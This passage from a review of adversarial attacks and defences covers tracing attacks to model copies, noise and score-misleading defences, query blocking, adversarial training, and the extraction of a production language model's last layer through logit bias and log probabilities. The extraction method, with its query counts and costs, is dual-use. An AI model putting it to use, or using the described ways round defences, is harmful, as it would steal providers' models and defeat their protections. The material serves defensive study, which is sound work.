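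This failure raises doubts about what the parser learned. There was only one network per combination of attributes, so every network used in testing, including those with tanh, had also appeared in training. The parser could have memorised peculiarities of the 135 networks without learning how tanh generally affects a perturbation. To find out, someone would have to train a second network of each design from a different random start and test the parser on attacks against the new networks.

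Yao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with source models that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer includes adversarial examples in the training data. The parser did much worse on attacks against these models, even when it had trained on such attacks. The researchers attribute this to weaker gradients, which differ less from one design to another. Defenders who use adversarial training to make their model harder to attack would therefore find it harder to tell whether an attack was computed on it.

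### Attacks that transfer are harder to trace

A substitute is most useful to an attacker when it resembles the target, which is also when the parser is most likely to confuse the two. Yao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on each of 27 versions of ResNet9 and tried them on all the others. They compared how often the attacks succeeded with how often the parser mistook one version for another.

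Perturbations from ReLU networks seldom worked on tanh or ELU networks, and the parser seldom confused ReLU networks with either. Perturbations transferred easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, and the parser often mixed these up. Yao and colleagues examined two pairs of networks more closely and found more similar gradients in the pair with easy transfer. Similar gradients would explain both the easy transfer and the parser's errors, because the attacker's steps would produce similar perturbations on either network.

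This matters because defenders mostly investigate attacks that worked. Suppose attackers use ten substitutes equally often. Nine are unlike the target. Their perturbations fool the target 10% of the time, and the parser identifies them correctly 95% of the time. The tenth is similar to the target. Its perturbations work 90% of the time, but the parser identifies it only half the time. The parser is right for 90.5% of all attacks. But half of the successful attacks come from the tenth substitute, so the parser is right for only 72.5% of successful attacks.

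Some attack methods are designed to transfer between models. One adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps, and another also alters the image at random during the attack. Yao and colleagues found these only slightly harder to parse than PGD. Accuracy from the estimated perturbation was 82.5% and 81.9% for the two methods, compared with 83.2% for PGD. Similarity between the two models seems to matter more than the attacker's technique.

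### What it means if the designs match

If the parser's output exactly matches the target model's design, the attacker may have used a stolen copy, or may have trained or downloaded another network with the same four attributes. The parser cannot distinguish between networks of the same design, so a match should be about equally likely in both cases. A match therefore barely changes the odds that the attacker used a stolen copy rather than a lookalike.

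Many models also share the same design. Yao and colleagues started from networks with 3-pixel filters, ReLU and no pruning because this is the usual design, then modified them to get the other versions. A match with an ordinary ResNet18 would therefore fit a great many models. A match with an unusual private design would be stronger evidence that the attacker knew something about the target, but they might know only the design. Someone could learn from a job advertisement or a published paper that a company uses tanh and 7-pixel filters, without ever seeing the model's weights.

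A mismatch is more useful in principle, since a perturbation from a tanh network can't have come from a ReLU target. But if the parser does as well on attacks against the target as it did on average, it will get at least one of the four attributes wrong in 54% of direct PGD attacks. A defender who took any mismatch as proof of a substitute would wrongly attribute all of those attacks to one. Using only the activation function would cut this error to 15%, but would also miss every substitute with the same function as the target.

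Yao and colleagues also use the parser's findings for defence, by giving the target different attributes from the source.

### Giving each customer a different copy

Model parsing relies on whatever differences happen to exist between models. A company that sells its model can create differences on purpose by giving each customer a slightly different copy and recording who has which copy.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (Zhang, Tann and Chang, 2021) considers a seller who trains one original model and derives a different copy for each buyer. Each copy runs inside tamper-proof hardware, so the buyer can submit images and read labels but can't extract the parameters. A dishonest buyer can still find an adversarial image for their own copy and try it on another buyer's, which *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) calls a replication attack.

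The idea of tracing such attacks goes back at least to *Sitatapatra* (2019), which borrowed the term "traitor tracing" from cryptography. It gave versions of a model different keys and trained a classifier on 5,000 adversarial images to identify which version each image came from, then tested the classifier on another 10,000. Attacks that made large, coarse changes were easier to trace.

*Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) designs the copies of a model from the start so that an attack can be traced to the copy it was computed on. In its example, a car owner uses their own self-driving car to work out how to deface a road sign so that other cars misread it. An investigator who has the sign wants to know which car the owner used.

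Every copy contains the same main classifier C and a small extra network, the tracer Tᵢ, which is different for each customer i. The output of the copy is

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x)

where C gives each label a value between 0 and 1, Tᵢ gives each a value between −1 and 1, and α is a small weight. Suppose C gives 0.55 to horse and 0.35 to cat, and α is 0.15. If an attacker pushes the tracer to −1 for horse and +1 for cat, the totals become 0.40 and 0.50, and the copy answers "cat" although C still prefers "horse".

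Fang and colleagues make the tracer easier to fool than C by training it to change its output sharply when someone adds tiny random noise to the image. An attacker looking only for the quickest way to change the label will therefore mostly end up fooling the tracer. Fang and colleagues train only one tracer and give each customer a copy with its outputs assigned to different labels. A perturbation that raises "cat" and lowers "horse" in one customer's tracer therefore affects other labels in another customer's.

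To trace an image, the investigator runs it through every copy. In each copy, the labels with the highest and second-highest totals are presumably the wrong label the attack produced and the right label, respectively. The investigator subtracts the tracer's value for the right label from its value for the wrong one. If the result is 1.6 for one customer's copy and −0.1 for another's, the attack was more likely computed on the first copy. This method doesn't require the original image or an estimate of the perturbation.

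With five copies and α at 0.15, Fang and colleagues traced between 90.2% and 98.0% of images to the right copy across three datasets and four attacks, while guessing would give 20%. The models lost less than one percentage point of standard accuracy. All four attacks, including Boundary and HopSkipJump, were decision-based, meaning the attacker saw only labels. They still left a usable trace because the seller had planted differences between the copies that affected the attacks. Model parsing, which had no such help, recovered almost nothing from Square, even though Square's attacker sees scores.

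How often tracing succeeds depends on how sensitive the tracer is to noise. In a test on CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues trained tracers whose output vector turned by different angles when they added noise. With a 15-degree turn, they traced 31.8% of the images, and with a 75-degree turn, they traced 98.0%.

The overall scores include many attacks that fooled only the attacker's own copy, which an investigator could trace just by checking which copy they fool. Of 1,000 HopSkipJump images at α = 0.15, 892 were of this kind. Fang and colleagues traced all 892, but only 81 (75%) of the 108 that also fooled other copies. For QEBA, another decision-based attack, they traced 94% of the 342 images that transferred. As in model parsing, attacks that transfer seem harder to trace, although a well-designed tracer reduces the difference.

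More customers also make tracing harder. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, Fang and colleagues still traced more than 96% of images with ten copies. Their basic scheme allows up to 90 copies for a ten-label classifier. If accuracy is 98% with five copies, each of the four copies the attacker didn't use has roughly a 0.5% chance of outscoring the one the attacker used. If those chances were independent, accuracy with 90 copies would be about 64%. It would probably fall more slowly than that, because when an image has a weak trace, several copies are likely to outscore the correct one. Still, a carmaker with a million customers would need a different way to generate copies.

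### Masks and collusion

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, make each copy of the model ignore a different random set of pixels. An attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel that the model ignores, so the perturbation should be small there. They give one method for investigators who have the original image and another for those who don't.

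*Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, explains the calculation for the easier case. The investigator subtracts the original image from the adversarial one, then averages the size of the changes over the pixels that each copy ignores. The copy with the lowest average is the likely source. For example, if the perturbation on a four-pixel image is (0.001, −0.002, 0.03, −0.02), a copy that ignores the first two pixels scores 0.0015 and one that ignores the last two scores 0.025, so the first copy is the likely source.

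With ten copies and one attacker, Hu and colleagues identified the source of 91.0% to 97.4% of the images that transferred. The averages aren't exactly zero because the two score-based attacks they used take random steps that change some ignored pixels too. Ignoring about half of the pixels reduced VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 80.9%, a loss few sellers would accept, although Hu and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as largely intact. ResNet18 lost about two points.

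Customers can also combine their copies to make an attack harder to trace. Fang and colleagues tested a buyer with two copies who looked for images that fooled both, which shifted the attack from the individual tracers towards the shared main classifier. Tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Training a different main classifier for each copy restored it to 97.5%, but the seller can then no longer train one classifier for everybody.

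Hu and colleagues designed their masks so that each pair of copies shares a different set of ignored pixels. When two attackers merge their images, the changes should still be small at the pixels both copies ignore. Hu and colleagues correctly identified both attackers 54% to 91% of the time, depending on the attack and how the images were merged, compared with about 2% for guessing among the 45 possible pairs. Their method requires the original image and the number of attackers, and an investigator may have neither. Checking every pair also gets slow, since 1,000 customers make 499,500 pairs.

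### What tracing to a copy proves

Both scoring rules pick the best-fitting copy, even if the attacker used none of the copies. If someone computes a perturbation on an unrelated substitute, one customer's tracer will still give the largest difference, and one customer's mask will still give the lowest average. An investigator therefore needs a threshold for how well a copy must fit before they accuse anyone, and would have to set it using attacks computed on models outside the group of copies.

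Fang and colleagues' tracer also depends on the parameters staying secret. Someone who extracts them from a copy can see that the tracer is a separate network, remove it, and attack the main classifier alone. This method could therefore easily miss the theft of the model itself, which is the most serious leak in Wang and colleagues' proposal.

If the trace is correct, it shows that someone used a particular customer's copy, so the seller learns whose access to investigate. It doesn't show that the customer did it, since a thief could have taken the car or the account. It also doesn't show that the parameters or anything else leaked, because Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the labels every buyer receives.

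More recent work on tracing often relies on evidence that adversarial examples don't provide. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) matches generated images to one of 1,000 users using a message that the model hides in every image it produces. An adversarial example has no such message because the attacker, not the classifier, makes it.

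To show that a model is stolen, an owner usually tests the suspect model itself. In *DeepTracer* (2025), the owner trains the model to give a chosen label to specially constructed inputs, then checks how often the suspect model does the same. A rate above 20% counts as evidence of theft. When an attacker knew how the owner built these inputs and tried to remove the behaviour, the stolen model still gave the chosen label 27.1% of the time. But the owner must query the suspect model, which is impossible if the attacker keeps the stolen copy private and sends out only finished images.

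## Changing the model once the attack is known

Suppose a defender has completed the first three steps and knows whether the attacker had gradients, scores or only labels. Researchers have tested model changes that would suit each case.

### If the attacker had gradients

An attacker who has copied the target model's parameters keeps them whatever the defender does next. The defender can only make the copy less useful by deploying a different model. Yao and colleagues measured how much this helps when the new model's attributes differ from the source model's.

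They used the 27 versions of ResNet9 from their transfer experiment, trained on CIFAR-10, and PGD perturbations with an L∞ bound of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy (the share of adversarial examples that the target model still classifies correctly) and standard accuracy on unaltered images.

| Attributes that differ from the source model | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
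| None | 0% | 90.7% |
| Sparsity | 10.9% | 90.6% |
| Kernel size | 31.2% | 90.4% |
| Kernel size and sparsity | 34.6% | 90.1% |
| Activation function | 50.1% | 91.7% |
| Activation function and sparsity | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Activation function and kernel size | 63.3% | 91.1% |
| All three | 66.3% | 91.2% |

Changing the activation function makes the most difference, and changing the sparsity adds at most about 3 points once another attribute has changed. Even with all three attributes changed, the new model gets about a third of the old adversarial images wrong, compared with about 9% of unaltered images.

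The figures show no loss of standard accuracy from the change, probably because they are averages. The 90.7% in the first row equals the average accuracy of all 27 networks. Most defenders would start from the usual design, with ReLU, 3-pixel filters and no pruning, which is also the most accurate of the 27 at 94.4%. Changing all three attributes would lower its accuracy to between 87.2% and 90.5%, a loss of 4 to 7 points.

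The defender also probably doesn't need to identify the source model. In the first row, the source and target have the same attributes, and the 0% suggests that they are the same network. A defender in that position can move away from their own current design, which they know without parsing the attack.

Parsing could help if the attacker's substitute has a different design from the target, because a defender who changes the target without parsing might make it more like the substitute. As a rough illustration, suppose the substitute is one of the 27 networks and the gains in the table apply to every pair of networks. A defender who picked a new design at random would get an average robust accuracy of about 49%. One who avoided the attributes the parser predicted would get about 62%, or about 13 points more, assuming the parser is as accurate as it was on estimated PGD perturbations and makes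 independent errors on each attribute. But attacks made with a substitute whose activation function differs from the target's already fail about half the time, so the defender may have had little reason to change the model.

Yao and colleagues don't report what happens when a defender retrains a network of the same design from a different random start. Some of the old perturbations would presumably fail on that network too, because its parameters would be different. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the 66.3% comes from the new attributes and how much from retraining alone.

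Yao and colleagues also tested only perturbations made before the change. An attacker who gets the new model's gradients can run PGD again, which took ten steps per image in their experiments. The new model has had only ordinary training, and the first row of the table shows how such a network performs against an attacker who has its gradients. The change therefore helps only until the attacker obtains the new model or finds a better substitute.

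How much time a new model gives the defender depends on how the attacker got the old one. If the attacker broke into a server, the defender has to secure that server before a new model will help. If the developer publishes its models' parameters, the attacker can download the new ones on the day of release.

### Hiding the gradients

A defender might instead use gradient masking to make the gradients useless. For example, the defender could round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative of the loss is zero almost everywhere. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the derivative, which is also zero, and returns the original image. Robust accuracy against FGSM would equal standard accuracy.

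The model may still be easy to fool. A change of 0.03 moves a pixel from 0.54 to 0.57, which the model rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. The network's input then changes by 0.1, more than three times as much as the attacker changed the pixel. An attacker can find such changes by leaving out the rounding step when computing the gradient, or by running Square.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that hidden gradients can give a false sense of security. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) recounts how adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs against a particular defence, soon broke many of the defences that relied on hidden gradients. This is a particular danger for Wang and colleagues' proposal, because a defender who has identified a gradient-based attack will naturally test the modified model with the same attack, and hidden gradients will make it pass. To find out whether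 the model has improved, the defender also has to try attacks from the other families and at least one adaptive attack.

### Returning less information

If the attacker used scores, the simplest response is to stop returning them. This would slow the attack, since Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack needed over 200 times as many queries as their attack with scores. But it would take the scores away from honest customers, who use them to judge when the model is likely to be wrong. For example, a clinic might send every skin photograph with a score below 0.90 to a doctor, which it couldn't do with labels alone.

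Removing the scores doesn't move the decision boundary, so label-only attacks still work. The task is easier for an attacker who doesn't need the change to the input to be small. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) attacked classifiers on ten datasets using only accept-or-reject answers and evaded them more than 95% of the time on average.

Rounding the scores is a compromise that should slow the attack without stopping it. If a small change to an image moves the probability of "horse" from 0.70 to 0.7003, a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.70 both times, and the attacker learns nothing from the comparison. The attacker can make changes large enough to alter the rounded score, but these give a less precise estimate of the gradient.

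### Adding noise

A provider can also make the scores less reliable. In Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, the provider adds fresh random noise to every image before the model classifies it. An attacker who estimates the gradient by nudging the image in a random direction u then measures

[ f(x + σu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂) ] / σ

where σ is the size of the attacker's nudge, ν is the size of the provider's noise, and v₁ and v₂ are two random draws. If ν is much larger than σ, most of the difference comes from the noise, and dividing by a small σ magnifies it. The ratio ν/σ therefore determines how well the defence works.

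However, the attacker chooses σ and can make it larger. When σ and the defender's noise were both 0.01 on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed. Qin and colleagues say that earlier work on noise overlooked this response and so overestimated what a little noise can do. One such study, *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), reported that even small noise can neutralise most query-based attacks. A larger σ does, however, make the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate.

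Qin and colleagues also let the attacker send each image several times and average the outputs, and kept the settings that worked best for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, noise with ν = 0.02 reduced standard accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. The share of attacks that had not succeeded after 10,000 queries rose from 3% to 47.8% for Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, but only from 1% to 5% for NES and from 2% to 11.6% for Square.

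More noise gives better protection if the model has been trained to handle it. Qin and colleagues trained the model further on noisy images and then raised ν to 0.05. Standard accuracy was 92.4%, and the failure rates were 51.6% for NES and 37.8% for Square.

They conclude that averaging helps the attacker only to a limited extent. This fits NES on ImageNet, where repeating each query ten times within the same budget slightly raised the failure rate because the attacker had fewer steps left. It doesn't fit Square on CIFAR-10, where ten repeats cut the failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% with no increase in the budget, undoing more than half of the defence's effect.

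The theory doesn't guarantee much either. Qin and colleagues prove upper limits on the attacker's error, and these limits grow with ν/σ. Fu and colleagues point out that a defender needs a lower limit, below which the attacker's error could not fall.

### Misleading scores

Noise sometimes changes the label as well as the scores, which lowers standard accuracy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* by changing the scores only after the model has chosen its label. Their method (AAA) sends the attacker in the wrong direction.

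As in Square, a score-based attacker usually keeps any change that reduces the margin between the score of the correct label and the highest other score, and succeeds once it falls below zero. The linear version of AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 (measured in logits) and reverses the order within each one:

reported margin = c − (true margin − c)

where c is the centre of the interval, so c = 3 for margins between 0 and 6. A true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who has reached 5 and finds a change that would bring the margin down to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2, and rejects the change. A change that moves the true margin back up to 5.5 looks like progress, because the reported margin falls to 0.5. The attacker ends up stuck near 6, where the reported margin is almost zero and the attack seems about to succeed.

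The same calculation keeps the probability of the top label close to a corrected value, so customers still get usable confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 3.52% to 2.46%. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed at about 94.8%. After 2,500 queries by the Square attack, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, the undefended network classified 0.09% of images correctly, while the network with AAA classified 80.59% correctly. The module adds about 0.15 milliseconds to the roughly one millisecond the network takes per image.

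Chen and colleagues noticed that an attacker could reverse the attack by looking for changes that raise the reported margin. After 100 queries, this reduced accuracy with the linear version from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore designed a second version based on a sine curve, in which the reported margin rises over part of each interval and falls over the rest. Accuracy with this version was 78.34% against the ordinary attack and 76.41% against the reversed one.

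Fu and colleagues found a way around both versions. Their attacker looks for lower margins until progress stops, then looks for higher ones, and keeps switching whenever progress stops again. This works on the sine curve because one of the two directions is always right.

Their own method, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), also uses intervals of length 6 but cuts each into 50 narrow bands. In every other band, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and in the bands between them it rises, so an attacker can't rely on either direction for long. With their settings, a true margin of 5.1 becomes 5.37, while a true margin of 5.0 becomes 0.30. An attacker who moves from 5.1 to 5.0 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. Every smaller true margin in the interval produces a reported margin above 0.30, so any further progress within the interval looks worse than what the attacker already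 has.

Fu and colleagues tested the defences by running Square, with a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended network had classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy of one network, WideResNet-50, under four tactics.

| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Random noise (ν = 0.02) | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
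| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept some worse results, at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse results, but less often over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

A defender should judge each column by its lowest number, since the attacker can choose the tactic. By that measure, DLD is best, at 60.9%. It protects the network mainly by forcing the attacker to give up a method that would otherwise succeed almost every time. The tactic that works best against DLD, shown in the last row, is weak in general and leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%.

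Fu and colleagues describe 60.9% as the result when both sides play their best strategy, but they considered only these four tactics and Square. Each earlier method in this line of work also looked strong until someone designed an attack for it. A cleverer attacker could lower the 60.9%, so it is better read as the most a defender can hope for in the worst case.

DLD also distorts the scores substantially, even though it leaves the labels unchanged. In a classifier with two labels, changing the margin from 5.0 to the reported 0.30 lowers the top label's probability from 99.3% to 57%. The clinic that refers every photograph scoring below 0.90 would send this one to a doctor unnecessarily. Shorter intervals distort the scores less, but Fu and colleagues found that they weaken the defence.

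AAA and DLD leave the decision boundary in practically the same place, so attacks that don't use the scores, such as label-only and transfer attacks, work as before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't make the model more robust to someone with full access, but say it would still raise the model's robust accuracy against AutoAttack, and they call this increase undesirable. AutoAttack fails more often because it works from the altered outputs, but the adversarial images still exist. Athalye and colleagues warned about this kind of false reassurance.

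### Limiting queries and blocking similar ones

If an attacker uses only the model's labels, the provider has nothing else left to withhold. It can withhold labels by capping the number of queries or by refusing queries that look like part of an attack.

A query cap works badly while the service still returns scores. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 100 Square queries per image were enough to cut the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.8% to 39.4%, and few providers could set a cap that low. Label-only attacks usually need thousands of queries, so a cap becomes more practical once the provider has removed the scores. Attackers can also get around a cap by opening several accounts. Five free Clarifai accounts, with 2,500 queries each, would have covered the median NES attack.

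*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) looks for similar queries across all accounts. It takes many random samples of each incoming image's pixel values, turns each sample into a hash, a short code from which nobody can work out the original values, and keeps a small set of these codes as the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their codes and unrelated photographs share hardly any, so the provider refuses to answer if a new fingerprint overlaps enough with any stored one. Comparing codes takes much less computation than comparing images, so the system can search millions of past queries.

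Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks, including score-based and label-only versions of NES. It detected most of them within two to six queries, and the Boundary attack after fewer than 40 on average. When the provider rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept opening new accounts. An earlier system, from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), clears its records after each detection, and attackers who persisted against it succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

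Because storage is limited, Li and colleagues suggest deleting Blacklight's records every day or two. If an attacker got five answers before each detection and then waited two days for the records to be deleted, a median NES attack of 11,550 queries would take more than 12 years. Waiting is therefore impractical, and an attacker would do better to make the queries less alike.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against several countermeasures and found that it remained effective. In one test, they gave the attacker a perfect estimate of the gradient at every query, so the attack needed very few queries. Blacklight still detected all the attacks that imitated C&W and 81% of those that imitated PGD.

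Later studies are less encouraging. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on how many attacks a large class of these systems can detect at a given rate of false alarms. A provider who wants to catch attackers whose queries are less alike has to accept looser matches and so refuse more honest customers, such as those who send consecutive frames of a video. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), which came three years after Blacklight, reaches the conclusion in its title.

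Query blocking can't stop a transfer attack, because the attacker sends a single finished image that resembles nothing in the records. Li and colleagues recommend combining Blacklight with a model trained to resist adversarial images computed on substitute models. Blacklight doesn't depend on Wang and colleagues' distinction between attackers who use scores and those who use labels, because both send similar images and the provider can block them without knowing which kind they are.

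### Adversarial training as the alternative

Adversarial training also works when the developer hasn't identified the attack. Training the model on adversarial examples moves the decision boundary itself, which can help against attackers with any kind of access.

Chen and colleagues compared adversarial training with AAA on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network was trained to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy after 2,500 queries from the Square attack.

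| Defence | Standard accuracy | L∞, ε = 8/255 | L2, ε = 0.5 | L2, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| AAA, linear | 94.8% | 80.6% | 92.6% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 79.0% | 25.2% |
| Both | 87.0% | 80.1% | 84.3% | 73.7% |

AAA does better in every column, but the comparison favours it because it was built to stop attacks like Square and the attacker in these tests didn't adapt. Against someone with a copy of the model, AAA would add no real protection. Adversarial training would keep some of its effect, but no more than the table shows, because that attacker could run Square too.

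The last column shows the main weakness of adversarial training. A model trained against one norm and bound does much worse when the attacker uses larger perturbations under a different norm. Identifying the norm could help, since a defender who learned that attackers were using large L2 perturbations could train against those. Choi and colleagues successfully trained against inferred attackers, which gives some support to this approach, although their models were far simpler.

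Adversarial training also requires extra computation, which Chen and colleagues put at several times that of ordinary training. It lowered standard accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These were models from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less, but Fu and colleagues (2026) still list lower standard accuracy, heavy computation and poor performance on unfamiliar attacks as drawbacks.

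Adversarial training lowers accuracy for every customer but helps only when someone attacks. Suppose one in every 1,000 images a service receives is adversarial. By the table's figures, adversarial training would cause about 78 more mistakes on the 999 ordinary images and prevent about 0.67 mistakes on the adversarial one. It would be worthwhile only if being fooled by an attacker harmed the provider more than about 115 times as much as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true of a face-recognition lock, but probably not of a service that sorts holiday photographs.

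A defence can reduce accuracy less when it is combined with another. Qin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tolerate random noise well, so they could add more of it. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to an adversarially trained network raised the share of Square attacks that failed from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered standard accuracy from 89.5% to 87.4%. On ImageNet, it raised the share from 15.9% to 38.6% and lowered standard accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%.

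A provider can run AAA, DLD or Blacklight before anyone attacks, so it has little reason to wait until a score-based attack has been identified. Identification could be more useful for deciding whether to retrain the model, replace it, or stop giving customers scores, though mistakes in these decisions also do the most harm. If a provider removed the scores because it mistook a transfer attack for a score-based one, it would take a useful service away from its customers without hindering the attacker.

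## Language-model services: what attackers obtained and what providers changed

Commercial providers of language models have had to decide what to withhold from attackers. A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries, and turns the logits into probabilities. Customers' programs send text to the model through an API, and some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the generated text.

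### How scores revealed part of the model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to extract some of a model's parameters. Their attack isn't meant to fool the model, so it involves no adversarial example. But it shows that access to scores and access to parameters are less separate than the three families of attack suggest.

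Just before computing the logits, the model has a hidden state, a list of h numbers that summarises the text so far. The model multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (a, b), and its logits are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt produces the hidden state (1, 2) and the logits (1, 2, 3, 0). Another produces (3, 1) and (3, 1, 4, 5). A third produces (4, 3) and (4, 3, 7, 5), which is the sum of the first two lists of logits. Every later list will also be a weighted sum of those two, because all the lists lie on one plane in a four-dimensional space. An attacker who sees only logits can therefore find the size of the hidden state, which is two here,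 by counting how many lists they need before every new one is a weighted sum of those they already have.

For a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than h lists and does the same count. Because of rounding errors, no list is an exact sum of the others, so the attacker looks for the point where new lists add almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues estimated the size to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

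The same lists reveal W up to an unknown h × h matrix. In the example, the attacker learns which plane the logits lie on, but not which directions on it correspond to a and b.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token, the one the model normally ranked first. If they added 20 to a token's logit and its log probability came out 17 above the reference token's, its original logit was 3 below the reference token's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering all the logits for one prompt takes 25,000 queries.

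They tested five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

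OpenAI confirmed all five sizes but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the layer itself only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the total. An attacker who has only this layer can't compute the model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

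### What OpenAI and Google changed

The researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same query.

This raised the cost of the attack but did not prevent it. An attacker who can set the bias but sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that token instead. The bias needed shows the difference between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this attack takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 before. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much, which would raise the cost of recovering gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's last layer from about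 $2,000 to $20,000. Hiding an image classifier's scores slowed Ilyas and colleagues' attack far more, by a factor of over 200. The logit bias probably explains much of this difference, because it lets a customer adjust the model's output directly, and image classifiers have nothing similar.

Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had never offered it and was not vulnerable. But customers use logit bias to control what a model writes, for example to keep it from using certain words. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers block tokens but not promote them, which would preserve some of these uses.

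A provider could also change the model itself by adding extra dimensions to the last layer and filling them with random noise too weak to affect the text. In one test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden state of 1,024 numbers instead of 768. This would mislead an attacker about the model's size, but OpenAI and Google chose to change the interface instead.

The providers didn't have to identify the attack, because the researchers told them what they had done and obtained. The case is therefore evidence about only the proposal's last step. A provider might have spotted the attack in its query log, where the same short prompt would appear thousands of times with the bias applied to different tokens in turn. Carlini and colleagues list such detection as a possible defence, but warn that attackers have often evaded earlier versions.

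In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. From nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities, they estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden state had at most 4,600 to 4,650 numbers. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted answers could only push the estimate up. This reasoning only weakly supports an exact number, because some models' hidden sizes are not powers of two, such as Babbage-002's 1,536 and GPT-2 XL's 1,600.

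They also found that the set of logits a model can produce works as a signature. Each model's lists of logits lie in a different subspace, like the plane in the example, so one full list can identify the model that produced it, even if the prompt is unknown. When they tested this on saved versions of a small open model, a list from one version didn't fit the subspaces of the versions saved just before and after it. Customers could use the signature to check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model.

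Once somebody has worked out the subspace, they can get another full list with about 800 queries instead of 25,000, and they can publish the subspace for others to use. Restricting the API afterwards doesn't erase this knowledge. Retraining the last layer should make the old subspace useless, because the subspace changes with the parameters. Wang and colleagues had this kind of change to the model in mind, but an attacker could measure the new subspace if the API still allowed it.

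Researchers disagree about whether providers should respond when attackers can learn a model's size. Finlayson and colleagues don't think providers need to change anything. They argue that a competitor can't rebuild a model from its size and that customers benefit from being able to check what they are paying for. Carlini and colleagues treated the same leak as a vulnerability to fix.

### Rivals who train on a model's answers

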